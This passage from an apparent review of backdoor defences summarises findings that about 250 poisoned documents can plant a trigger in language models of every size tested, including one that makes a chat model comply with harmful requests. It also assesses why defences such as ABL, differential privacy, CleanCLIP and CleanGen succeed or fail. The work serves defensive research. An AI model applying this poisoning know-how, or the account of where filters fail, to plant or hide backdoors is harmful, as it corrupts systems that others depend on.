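A backdoor planted by the defender may behave differently from the attacker's unknown one. Tuning ANP on a known attack carries the same risk. BD-VAX, which also plants backdoors, left more than a quarter of attacks working in Kim and colleagues' tests.

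### About 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Most experiments on classifiers poison between 0.3% and 10% of the data, which for a large language model would amount to billions of words.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred of these documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training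 tokens.

The team found the same pattern when it taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German and fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, so the figure of 250 may not hold for every attack.

A defence that isolates a fixed share of the data doesn't work when so little of the data is poisoned. If ABL isolated 1% of the largest training set, it would unlearn 2.6 billion tokens, of which at most 420,000 could be poison. Even if it ranked the documents perfectly, at least 99.98% of those tokens would be clean.

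ABL's ranking would also fail in this case, because it selects examples with low loss and the poisoned documents would keep a high loss throughout training. A model can't predict random tokens, so its average loss on them can't fall below about $\ln(200{,}000)\approx 12.2$ for a vocabulary of 200,000. A filter for high loss might catch these documents, but it should have more trouble with poison written in fluent German.

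The guarantee from differential privacy also depends on the number of poisons. By the earlier calculation, the bound for 250 poisoned documents is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.018, assuming the unwanted outcome would otherwise occur 1% of the time. As the dataset grows, this requirement stays the same and a given $\varepsilon$ becomes easier to reach, so scale is less of an obstacle for differential privacy than for ABL.

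Repairing a model after training avoids the need to search the data for poisoned examples. Bansal and colleagues kept the number of poisoned pairs at 1,500 and varied the size of CLIP's training set. Before repair, the attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time at every size. After repair with CleanCLIP, it succeeded 24.7% of the time with 500,000 training pairs, but only 7.7% with 3 million. The extra clean data seems to have made the repair easier, though it didn't prevent the backdoor.

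Continued training on clean text is less dependable. In the language-switching tests, it weakened the backdoors slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been spread over the training batches. Souly and colleagues had too few cases to explain the differences.

### Weights or inputs?

There is good reason to expect defences that act on weights to transfer better than those that act on inputs. An input filter depends on assumptions about what a trigger looks like, and triggers differ greatly between pictures and text. Even within text, ONION, which looks for words that don't fit their context, does poorly when the trigger is a writing style, because no single word is out of place. Weights are matrices in every kind of model, and the same projection has removed backdoors from vision transformers and language models.

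Unlike methods that change the training objective or prune neurons, *CleanGen* (2024) leaves the model's weights unchanged and checks each token during generation. If the suspect model assigns a token a much higher probability than a second, reference model does, CleanGen replaces it with the reference model's choice. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, and the method isn't limited to one form of trigger. However, it requires running a second model, and it fails if both models have the same backdoor.

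Editing weights transfers well beyond classifiers, but the rules for choosing which weights to edit often don't. ANP's rule ruined a diffusion model, and CROW's worked on Llama but not on Qwen. Most of the repairs with the strongest results relied on a trigger or a suspect prompt: NEEDLE was given the trigger, Diff-Cleanse reconstructed it, and *Backdoor Sentinel* started from a prompt that a detector had caught. Kim and colleagues present NEEDLE as a complement to methods that find triggers, so the quality of the repair depends on the search that precedes it.
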